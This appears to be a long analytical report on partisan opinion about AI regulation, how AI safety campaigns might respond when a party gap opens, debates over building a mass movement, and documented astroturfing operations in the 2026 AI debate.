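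People chose a proposal aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than one aimed at innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. British respondents also preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference on this. An even split between the American parties, like the one Fox found, would produce that result.

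Left–right ideology made no difference to which proposals people preferred. Their views of how risky, unpredictable and personally important AI is did predict whether they preferred safety. This is limited evidence about party differences in the United States, because the test used ideology rather than party and combined all seven countries, with Americans making up only a seventh of the sample. If ideology had changed American choices by 14 points and had no effect anywhere else, the combined figure would have been about 2 points.

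There is less evidence about British parties. British voters differ by party on some AI arguments, since Diffusion's survey found that Conservatives and Greens reacted very differently to a message about innovation. But that survey and the seven-country experiment each took place only once, at the end of 2025, so neither can show whether differences between British parties are growing. Britain may not follow the American pattern, in which the president played a role, because no British party leader has been so closely identified with one side of the question.

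Americans are also unusually worried. Tech Brew (2025) cites a global Pew survey in which 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 42% felt both equally. In the United States, 50% were more concerned that year. But high concern is distinct from a large partisan gap. American concern reached its highest level in both 2023 and 2026, with a different party more worried each time.

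### What has polarised and what has not

Democrats and Republicans have moved closer since 2021 on whether AI worries them, although they have moved apart by about 6 points since 2025. The 7-point gap is small compared with the one on climate change, which Gallup put at 49 points in 2017. Campaigns should worry more about how far liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans have moved in opposite directions. People at the ideological ends of a party are more likely to vote in its primaries and become activists, so candidates may hear from a more divided public than Pew's averages show.

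Republicans used to be more pessimistic than Democrats about AI's effect on jobs, but Democrats have become much more pessimistic and now exceed them. There is no sign of a Republican backlash. Confidence in government has polarised in a sense, but it mostly depends on which party holds the presidency.

There is no comparable evidence that support for safeguards has polarised. Majorities of Republicans want outside control of AI in every poll here that asked them about it directly, even in Georgia in the last weeks of an election. Their support is weaker than Democrats' when the question is about doing more than the present government does, but nearly as strong when it describes a specific rule. That could change without showing up in these polls, because most of them were conducted only once. Opinion on the pace of development is the most important to track. If AP-NORC repeated its question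 and the Republican share had dropped below 50%, most Republicans would no longer share the Democrats' view.

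## What to do when a gap opens

When a campaign sees one party's support fall, it risks reacting to noise if it changes course and ignoring real damage if it waits. It can't decide from the size of the gap alone, because the same gap can be a reason to carry on, find a new messenger or stop. Campaigners also disagree about whether anyone should be building mass support for AI safety at all.

### Who moved, and why

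Suppose a campaign for a safety law interviews the same 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans before its advertisements start and again six months later. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.55, the margin of error is about 3 points for each party's change and 4 points for the change in the gap between the parties. The table shows four possible results.

| What happened | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Partisan gap |
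|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties moved towards the law | 60% → 70% | 50% → 54% | +10 → +16 |
| Democrats moved, Republicans stayed put | 60% → 70% | 50% → 50% | +10 → +20 |
| Republicans moved away | 60% → 64% | 50% → 42% | +10 → +22 |
| Voters stayed put, party leaders split | 60% → 61% | 50% → 50% | +10 → +11 |

The gap ends up almost the same whether Republicans ignore the campaign or turn against the law.

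When support for the law rises in both parties, the campaign should normally keep going, even if the gap between them has grown. The gap may have grown because Democrats found the message more convincing, or just because they saw it more often. An accident in the news could also have raised support in both parties, so the campaign should compare the results with those from places where it didn't advertise. If support rose as much among Republicans as among Democrats wherever both saw the advertisements equally often, the cheapest way to narrow the gap is to buy more advertising that reaches Republicans.

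A party whose views haven't changed is harder to interpret. Republicans may never have seen the message, or they may have distrusted the person delivering it. They may also have come to fear the technology but still dislike the proposed law. A new message test can separate these explanations. If the same message persuades Republicans when a retired general delivers it, the campaign should change its messenger. If they respond to an argument about weapons but not to one about jobs, it should focus on weapons. If they accept that the technology is dangerous but still oppose the law, the campaign could ask for less, such as compulsory tests before release instead of a licensing agency. A campaign that needs only Democratic votes, as it might in a state legislature, can accept the gap.

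When Republican support falls, the campaign should repeat the message test on Republicans alone to find out whether the message caused the drop before deciding whether to withdraw it. If the test shows a loss, the campaign should drop the message. If it shows none and support has fallen everywhere, a party cue is more likely to be the cause, and going silent probably won't bring anybody back. The campaign would do better to find Republicans who will defend the law in public.

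President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI may be an example of a cue causing polarisation. It required companies to report the results of some safety tests, and President Trump repealed it. Jason Green-Lowe, in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), argues for more lobbying on AI safety, drawing on his work at the Center for AI Policy, a group that wrote model legislation. One reader replied that the order alone had created lasting Republican opposition to something previously neutral. Green-Lowe blamed a general hostility to regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden did. But he added that the Republican congressional staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the new administration's position. If he is right, rewording the warning would have made little difference, and advocates should have found Republicans willing to endorse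 the policy before it took effect.

The last row of the table is the easiest to miss because the poll results look fine. Congress seems to have been in roughly this position in 2026. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports that members' views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans favouring a hands-off approach. But *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll that found negligible partisan differences among voters.

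When politicians are divided but voters aren't, more advertising to voters won't fix the division. The campaign should count co-sponsors and public statements, and watch for early signs that people who follow politics closely are adopting their leaders' positions. It could also show Republican legislators polls of their own districts, and narrow its demand to something members of both parties will sponsor.

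Politicians' positions can change quickly when voters are angry. Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*, citing Semafor, reports that a growing number of Republican candidates called for "guardrails" on data centres before the midterms. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of technology companies' use of the electricity grid. Talking Points Memo's *Breaking Down the Different Flavors of GOP Midterms Cope* reports that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a one-year halt to new data centre construction there, and that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay their own utility bills. Abbott and Husted both lost. Republicans could conclude that the two men changed position too late or that changing position doesn't help, and which conclusion they draw matters to a campaign that wants Republican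 votes.

### Setting the thresholds in advance

A tracking poll, like a message test, needs a threshold set in advance. Otherwise the people who wrote the message will explain away a bad result, and those who never liked the message will treat it as proof that the message failed.

The threshold should allow for the gap that already exists. *Both parties agree on AI, just not why*, a compilation of polls by the consultancy Penta, reports partisan gaps of 11 to 14 points on several AI questions, including 12 points on requiring a safety review before companies release new models. If a campaign treated any gap above 10 points as an emergency, these existing gaps would already qualify. Penta took the 12-point figure from the AI Policy Institute, the same pollster that called partisan differences negligible in June. The two descriptions may refer to different polls, but "negligible" is too vague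 for a decision rule.

Suppose the campaign polls the same 1,000 Republicans every month and compares each result with the first. The standard error of the change is 1.5 points. If a fall of 3 points triggers an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 2.3% in any month when opinion hasn't changed, and the chance of at least one in a year is up to 24%. Raising the threshold to 4 points cuts the yearly figure to less than 5%. But if support really is falling by a point a month, the 4-point threshold takes about a month longer to detect it.

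The first response to an alarm should be cheap. At Social Change Lab's budgeted price of roughly $8 a person, a new message test on 4,400 Republicans would cost about $35,000. A campaign can therefore afford to investigate many falls that turn out to be chance. Pausing the advertisements costs more, and withdrawing them for good may cost more still, so those decisions need stronger evidence. A simple rule is to act when

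probability of harm > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

For example, a two-month pause might waste $200,000 if the message is harmless, and leaving a harmful message on air might cost $1.8 million, including the cost of winning people back. The campaign should then pause if the probability of harm is above 10%. If permanently withdrawing a harmless message would also cost $1.8 million, because the campaign would have to start again, the campaign should withdraw the message only if it is probably harmful.

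A test result isn't itself a probability of harm. To get one, the campaign has to combine the result with what it believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that one message in 20 lowers Republican support by 6 points and the rest have no effect. A test on 4,400 Republicans has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which gives these probabilities:

| Estimated effect on Republican support | Probability that the message does harm | Response |
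|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 0.4% | Keep going |
| −3 points | 5% | Keep going |
| −4 points | 43% | Pause and test again |
| −5 points | 92% | Withdraw |

An estimate of −3 is statistically significant, but it doesn't change the probability of harm, because −3 is halfway between no effect and a loss of 6 points and so fits both equally well. If harmful messages typically caused a loss of 3 points instead of 6, the same estimate would raise the probability to 28%, although the smaller loss would also do less damage if the campaign did nothing about it. Before a message has gone out, when delay matters little, a campaign can be stricter and require that the test rule out serious harm.

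The harm from acting too late is the hardest to estimate. A campaign can replace a weak advertisement within weeks, but people who have come to see AI safety as the other party's cause may still see it that way after the advertisement stops. A campaign that believes this should give that harm a high value in its estimates, and so pause an advertisement at a lower probability that it is polarising people.

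### The case against a mass movement

Some people who want AI safety laws think that nobody should try to build a popular movement for them. The best-known statement of this view is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), by the policy writer Anton Leicht. He objects to advocates deliberately organising and funding a movement, and his argument has several premises worth judging separately.

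He starts from the claim that a movement has to simplify. Most people who want AI regulation aren't motivated by arguments about losing control of advanced systems, he says, so organisers will have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and inequality. The message tests support him, since extinction did badly in them and jobs did well in the American one. His opponents draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, who thinks the problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres share one cause, a small group of unaccountable executives and investors. On that view, people who join over a data centre are already close to the argument about catastrophe, though the tests can't show whether they would stay in the movement once it turned to that argument.

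Leicht's next premise is that the right policies keep changing and that popular movements can't change with them. If campaigners had built a movement around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold for computing power, its demands would now be unworkable. Road-safety campaigners could switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

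Green-Lowe offers a partial answer. His group's model bill would set up an Office of Standards to rewrite the technical thresholds as AI changed, so the public could demand the office and leave the thresholds to it. He also notes that a law that eventually becomes obsolete still protects people until then. Movements may also be more flexible than Leicht allows. Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as one that couldn't transfer its support to another issue, but many of the same voters have since gathered around the same leader over immigration. Their demands grew as they changed, however, so the example offers little reassurance to anyone who wants careful policy.

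If the movement's own demands can't hold it together, Leicht expects other causes to take it over. He argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that child safety groups and labour unions readily united against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it threatened each group's favourite bill. They have much less reason to support a law on the most advanced models when they could have one on their own subject. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains.

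Both could be right, because blocking a bill and passing one are different tasks. A broad coalition can stop something even if its members dislike it for different reasons. To pass a law on catastrophic risk, the members have to agree on what they want and rank it above their other demands. The 2025 Senate vote shows that a coalition can block a measure, but it is little evidence of whether one can pass such a law.

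Leicht also fears that an organised movement would discredit the support that already exists. He argues that the moratorium failed because senators believed that opposition to it was genuine. If advocates had spent the previous year cultivating activists on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls as manufactured. Some people tell him that votes count whoever organised them. He replies that legislators care about 5,000 activists only for what they suggest about everybody else. This is plausible, though a legislator who doubts the activists can consult an independent poll.

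The remaining premise is that a movement gives opponents a target. Experiments suggest that radical groups can help moderates whom the public sees as separate, but Leicht thinks safety organisations would struggle to look separate from a movement that shares their funders. Both sides rely mostly on examples, and two incidents give Leicht some support. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. Transformer reports that the man arrested over the attack on Sam Altman's home had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. Transformer argues in reply that organising gives angry people something better to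 do, and that decades of climate activism haven't produced the violence against oil executives that one might have feared.

### The case against staying quiet

Instead of building a movement, campaigners can work through experts and keep the language neutral. Supporters of this approach would hold forums where specialists settle the technical questions before the parties take sides, give journalists of different political leanings the same early access to findings, and stay on civil terms with AI ethics researchers without merging the two causes.

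Biden's executive order on AI is a difficult case for people who favour quiet advocacy. Advocates pursued it largely through experts and officials, with little public campaigning, but Republicans still sought to repeal it. The issue became partisan because the people who adopted the policy all belonged to one party.

Critics also doubt that experts alone have enough influence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a Social Change Lab report that described most advocacy as insider-focused, slow and disconnected from the public. McCoy argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it joins forces with groups with their own power. But the protest he and others want to enlarge is still small. The march Transformer attended in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

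Green-Lowe mainly argues that advocates can't avoid opposition by waiting. If they warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, people would question their sincerity, and if they said nothing, people would later ask why they had hidden the danger. He thinks careful outreach to both parties carries little risk. He would insist on sponsors from both parties for every bill, check open letters for insults to either side, and hire staff from whichever party the organisation lacks. He says most well-meaning people need about four hours of training to stop comparing AI to climate change or Covid at work.

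Those rules are sensible, but his evidence for them comes mostly from conversations with legislators and their staff, a small group who hear from lobbyists as part of their job. A national advertising campaign reaches millions of people who don't, and it invites a public reply. His experience is a good reason to believe that bipartisan lobbying seldom backfires, but only weak evidence that the same is true of mass campaigning.

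The argument about timing is stronger. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an essay about Green-Lowe's organisation, accepts that research is safer to fund, because failed research usually just wastes effort, while advocacy can make AI a partisan issue. But it argues that funders may have to take that risk if transformative AI could arrive within five years. This is the same threshold rule, applied to years instead of months. The sooner someone expects a catastrophe, the greater the risk of waiting for a perfectly safe way to campaign.

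In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made some progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. McCoy would also start from what people already care about. They disagree mainly about whether these groups should form one movement under the name AI safety. A campaign that can't decide could begin with separate groups, because it is much easier to unite them later than to split a movement that has a bad reputation.

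### If one party takes up the cause

A third position is that a campaign should stop resisting when one party adopts its issue. Large majorities of both parties' voters may support a law for years without any politician making it a priority, but a party that has run on the issue has a reason to pass it. In February, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) suggested that the Democrats campaigning on AI could write the rules in the next Congress. Miller and colleagues report that after these Democrats won, some members of Congress treated the result as a mandate to act against large technology companies.

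The record in the states supports working with one party before the other is ready. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both newly elected to Congress, as architects of two of the most sweeping state laws on AI. Both are Democrats, like Alex Bores of New York. A campaign that had waited for both parties might have had none of these laws to defend.

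The danger comes when power changes hands. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress, as Trump did with Biden's. A federal statute is harder to repeal but also harder to pass, and even a law that survives can fail if the next administration refuses to enforce it.

How much this matters depends on when the danger arrives. For example, one party could pass a strict law in 2029 that the other would repeal in 2033, or both parties could accept a milder law in 2033 and keep it. Someone who expects the most dangerous systems before 2033 should prefer the strict law, and someone who expects them later should prefer the milder one. Both laws can sometimes pass, because companies that have already paid to comply with the strict law may object less to the milder one. But if the fight over the strict law turns the other party against all regulation, the milder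 one may never pass.

### Attempts to keep both parties

Political groups have tried to avoid the choice by building a separate operation for each party. Leading the Future, the industry's network, used paired committees. Think Big supported its Democrats and American Mission supported its Republicans (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*), so each committee could use language that suits its own party. One of the network's first television advertisements, which didn't mention AI, promoted a Texas candidate as a "Trump Conservative" who would help defeat China.

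The network annoyed the White House by backing both parties. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking, who called the network's hiring of a Democratic operative "a slap in the face" in comments to NBC News. Popular Information thought the complaint had worked, because the network's first two advertisements praised a Republican and attacked a Democrat. Two advertisements are thin evidence, and the network went on to support Democrats such as Jared Moskowitz of Florida. A safety campaign that backs both parties should still expect loyalists in each to treat its work with the other as a betrayal.

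Humans First has tried separate outreach to the left and the right without the election spending. McCoy's title there is Head of Left Coalition. On the right, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a co-founder came from Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, and Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the founding document. The Dossier is hostile to the group and presents this as a progressive plot to infiltrate the right. Whether or not the charge is true, opponents will make it against any group that approaches conservatives with money or staff from elsewhere.

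Some advocates think campaigns should let conservatives make their own case. A reader's comment on the Transformer article argues that the populist right would be horrified by both extinction and a life on government payments, with no way to improve one's lot by working, if campaigners didn't present these as just more left-wing concerns. The essay *The current AI strategic landscape* also looks for arguments that would interest people on the right, but its author doesn't want to pretend to be conservative. A campaign can respect both points by finding real conservatives to speak for it and asking both parties for the same law.

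Campaigns can also meet people through institutions they already belong to. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends town halls, unions and churches, where a local member can raise the subject with people who know them. It also suggests approaching movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. That might bring in thousands of supporters, but it would make little sense for a campaign that still needs support from Republican senators.

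Legislators have tried to hold both parties together by offering each something it wants. NOTUS describes a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat that would set national safety guidelines and stop states from regulating AI developers, although NOTUS expected the bill to struggle for support in both parties. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted deadlock until the midterms and an opening for policy afterwards, so the new Congress will be a fair test of such bargains.

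There is little evidence that any of these methods works. The most encouraging case is the defeat of the moratorium, for which Leicht gives much of the credit to Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, two messengers whom Republicans couldn't dismiss as covert Democrats. But that campaign aimed to block something, and it can't be repeated without them. The climate videos designed for Republicans measurably affected people's understanding of climate change in two congressional districts, but that is a different subject from AI. Some politicians whom Leading the Future backed later called for regulation, so paying for a politician's campaign doesn't guarantee their position on AI.

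A campaign could test its outreach by choosing 40 House Republicans and arranging for local church members and business owners to visit 20 of them, picked at random. If one of the 20 unvisited Republicans co-sponsored the bill, at least seven of the visited ones would have to do so before chance became an unlikely explanation. Few kinds of outreach have an effect that large, which is one reason campaigners know so little about which kinds work.

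## Astroturfing in the AI debate

*Astroturfing* means presenting organised or paid support as independent public support while hiding who is behind it. For example, a campaign would be astroturfing if it paid a church member to ask her representative for an AI safety law and to keep quiet about the money. Her request would be persuasive partly because the representative would assume that nobody had hired her. Journalists and watchdogs documented several such operations in the AI debate during 2026. All the cases with invented people come from the industry side, while the clearest fault on the safety side is hidden donors. However, critics of the industry did much of the searching, which may have skewed these findings.

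### A test with three parts

An operation has to meet three conditions to count as astroturfing:

- **Independence:** it presents the support as coming from people or groups who are acting on their own.
- **Organisation:** somebody with an interest in the outcome arranged the support or paid for it.
- **Concealment:** nobody tells the audience about that.

A union that buses its members to a rally under its own banner is organising support openly. A retired engineer who writes anonymous letters against data centres hides her name, but if nobody asked her to write them, her opinion is as independent as it appears.

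People also use "astroturfing" loosely for different practices. A group with *hidden donors* speaks under its own name, but outsiders can't find out who pays for it, so the public is misled about who is paying to persuade them. *Fake supporters* don't exist, or don't hold the views they express, and they mislead the public about how many people agree. In *disclosed sponsorship*, a real person takes money to deliver a message and says who paid, which may annoy an audience but doesn't deceive it.

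The table applies the test to eight cases. Build American AI, which appears in several of them, is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network. It is a *dark-money group*, meaning it can spend on politics without naming its donors.

| Case | Presented as independent | Organised or paid for | Audience not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acutus, a news site with AI-written articles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
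| Two anonymous accounts on X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build American AI's list of supporters | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Build American AI's influencers | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Influencer posts traced to Urban Legend | Yes | Probably | Mostly |
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Public First Action | No | Yes | Partly |

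### Invented reporters and an invented activist

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth organisation Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen wrote for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concludes that Chen almost certainly doesn't exist and that the site almost certainly has no human reporters. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI industry. That affects whom Model Republic investigates, but it publishes enough evidence for others to check its findings.

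Its writer, Tyler Johnston, ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, and some real journalists draft with AI, so the site's code is better evidence. It included a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Timestamps showed that whoever approved the articles typically dealt with all the objections from an automated reviewer within 44 seconds. The operators published 42 articles despite the reviewer's overall verdict that they needed revision.

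Acutus offered readers "independent reporting" without naming an editor or an owner, so it clearly meets the conditions of independence and concealment. It is less clear who ordered the work. Model Republic found links between the site and Targeted Victory, the consulting firm run by one of Leading the Future's two leaders, and wrote in its headline that the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about the platform, that an outside vendor seemed to have used it without permission, and that it had dismissed the vendor. Obsolete, a newsletter whose author is critical of the industry, quotes the statement and calls it playing dumb. In the statement, Leading the Future concedes that a contractor for its network used Acutus, but doesn't say what the contractor was supposed to be doing.

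The anonymous accounts are a stronger case because Build American AI has admitted a link to them. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them. Obsolete reports that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected both accounts to the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the group then admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind them.

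John Doomer's posts included a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", a claim that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away, and a boast about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. The account made AI risk campaigners look dangerous, whereas astroturfing ordinarily makes a cause look popular. Researchers who study radical flanks have warned that opponents may tie moderate campaigners to extreme ones, and inventing an extremist lets opponents do this even when there is no real one.

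The rifle post appeared two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home. People associated with the super PAC blamed the attack on this kind of language. Neither Obsolete nor Transformer reports any sign that the attacker had seen the account. They also don't establish whether Build American AI asked its vendor for violent material or just for two lively accounts. One contractor was behind both accounts, so readers who thought they were watching two strangers argue were mistaken.

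Obsolete also mentions Johnston's finding that fake accounts with sexual profiles had boosted posts from groups linked to Leading the Future. This is much weaker evidence because anyone can buy such amplification, including an opponent who wants to embarrass the group, and automated accounts often share unrelated posts to look normal.

### Real people, recruited with money

Build American AI says that more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" advocates for American AI. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in Google's and Meta's advertising data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up. The group spent roughly a dollar per name if the advertisements produced the whole list, and Transformer thinks they produced most of it. People had viewed the advertisements between 10 and 12 million times by early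 March. Neither the group nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

The names seem to belong to real people, so these aren't fake supporters in the John Doomer sense. Buying advertisements to build a mailing list is also normal in politics. But the word "grassroots" is misleading, because it suggests to a legislator that half a million people organised themselves, when they only typed their details into a web page.

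It is also unclear what they thought they were supporting. In some advertisements, the group said "Congress must act now" or asked people to support a national standard, which someone who wants strict rules could endorse. But on its website, the group offers a letter for people to send to legislators, asking them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". In other advertisements, it openly attacked state-by-state rules. Polling 1,000 people drawn at random from the list on whether they want more or less regulation could settle the matter. Most Americans want more, so the result might embarrass the group.

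The list is probably useful even if hardly anyone on it cares. Transformer compares it with Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase set up. That group graded candidates on their crypto policies, organised local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol. Few supporters became effective organisers, but lobbyists could talk about the "crypto voter" instead of a handful of executives. Politicians found this hard to dismiss without seeming to dismiss some of their own constituents.

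In May Lorenz reported in WIRED that the marketing agency SM4 was offering influencers deals on behalf of Build American AI, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on the threat from Chinese AI. The agency had invited Lorenz herself to take part, and several other creators confirmed that they had received similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes her article at length in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

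The sample script began with "I just learned", said that China might get hold of the speaker's children's data, and ended "I'm Team USA!!!" This wording presents the speaker as a parent independently sharing alarming news, when they would be reading out an agency's text. The offers show what the campaign wanted, but not how many creators accepted.

There is better evidence about an earlier phase, in which lifestyle influencers praised American AI without dwelling on China. Two of them, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't say who was paying. Their followers knew the posts were paid for but couldn't tell that the sponsor was a political group. The Tech Oversight Project calls such posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which goes too far. A third influencer had 1.4 million followers. The Insider's Russian-language report *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию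 в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found that somebody had later edited her post to name Build American AI as a partner, probably after most of her followers had seen it.

OpenAI and Palantir denied funding Build American AI or Leading the Future. Transformer, citing Lorenz, writes that the agency said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. If the agency was right, the network's leaders were much more involved with this campaign than they admit they were with Acutus.

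In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described a larger operation involving more than 8,000 posts, mostly on X. Their links sent readers to articles through mycreator.studio, which recorded the creator and campaign that had brought each reader. Several clues connect this address to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. For instance, after the redirect, many of the links carried a tag naming the firm as the source of the visit. According to an old copy of its terms, the firm pays creators for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up.

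Most of the posts were about other subjects, but Model Republic counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI, with more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to take part. The articles they promoted mostly attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on chips and China. Most posts had no sponsorship label. Some of the articles were probably also paid for, including four out of five on the site Trending Politics, which had filed them as sponsored.

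There is good evidence that the influencers stood to earn money, but little evidence of who was paying them. Only one post named a backer, Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* acknowledges that nothing conclusive connects Nvidia to the campaigns, although several of them served its interests. It also states without qualification that two dark-money groups paid all the influencers, which Model Republic had not claimed. Outlets often drop caveats when they retell another outlet's investigation, and a campaign that repeats the stronger version may have to retract it.

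**Creators on the safety side.** Groups that warn about AI also pay people with large audiences to reach more viewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, which got 1.8 million views.

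These arrangements were organised and paid for, and neither side denies it. ControlAI's founder discussed the strategy with the newspaper, and Green sent a statement. Whether they were astroturfing depends on concealment, and the report doesn't describe what notice viewers saw. If the videos named ControlAI as the sponsor, this was disclosed sponsorship, not astroturfing. If they carried only a general notice of paid promotion, ControlAI's fault would be the same as that of the lifestyle influencers, who disclosed that they were paid but not who paid them.

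Green said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of opinions and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. He added that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI's sponsorship evidently didn't secure his agreement, or at least didn't stop him from disagreeing publicly.

Other AI safety funding reaches creators less directly. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society. Someone who followed a creator for romance novels and started seeing videos about AI would be unlikely to guess that a quota was involved. The Inquirer doesn't say whether the fellows mentioned it. A quota leaves creators more freedom than a script, and one fellow,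 Janet Oganah, posts about AI mostly in connection with work. But a creator who chose the subject because a fellowship required it did not take it up spontaneously, and followers could reasonably want to know that.

### Real organisations and their backers

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they both supported the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which merged their competing California ballot proposals. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media only the year before.

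Soon afterwards, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition began asking child-safety groups to endorse policies much like those in the Act. The San Francisco Standard discovered that OpenAI was funding the coalition entirely. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which relays the newspaper's findings, neither the coalition's messages to these groups nor its website marketing mentioned the company. The blog of Mysterium VPN, a software firm, is a weaker source that draws on the same reporting. It adds that three OpenAI lawyers had set up the committee and that its emails named Common Sense as the sponsor.

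Futurism reports that at least two organisations withdrew when they found out. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, declined to join because he didn't want OpenAI writing its own rules for how it deals with children. One unnamed leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading" but did not call them lies. The French article *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports that coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the strictest law in the country on children's safety with AI. This reply defends the bill but doesn't explain the emails. OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo.

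OpenAI had publicly supported the Act before the coalition made its debut, so anyone who followed the bill closely knew the company's position. But the recipients of those emails didn't know that OpenAI was also behind the coalition, and for them all three conditions were met. The case is more complicated for the wider public, because the members were real organisations and most of them may well have believed in the proposals. Their endorsements were genuine, but the people who gave them didn't know a fact that mattered to several of them.

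**OpenAI and Leading the Future.** On 1 June OpenAI published standards for political advocacy on AI, under which groups should "not use tactics like astroturfing". The emails sent for its own coalition a few months earlier probably did not meet that standard. In the same post, OpenAI said that it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations. But Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, had told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say".

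Leading the Future's spokesman said that neither the super PAC nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that neither the company nor Greg Brockman and his wife had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, who donated to the super PAC that funds Leamer's group. His messages are evidence of how somebody inside the network saw its backers, but they don't prove that OpenAI paid. The difference may matter little to legislators, because congressional offices routinely describe what the super PAC wants as what OpenAI wants, according to an AI policy strategist quoted in Obsolete.

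Public First Action, the main election group on the safety side, also has hidden donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found from public filings that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that the group didn't use it to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom voters can't identify.

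Anthropic's condition also restricts election spending less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $30 million, of which $20 million can be spent only on public education. If it would otherwise have split the money equally between education and elections, the condition cuts its election spending from $15 million to $10 million. But if it had planned to spend $20 million on education anyway, the condition changes nothing, because the other $10 million can still go to elections.

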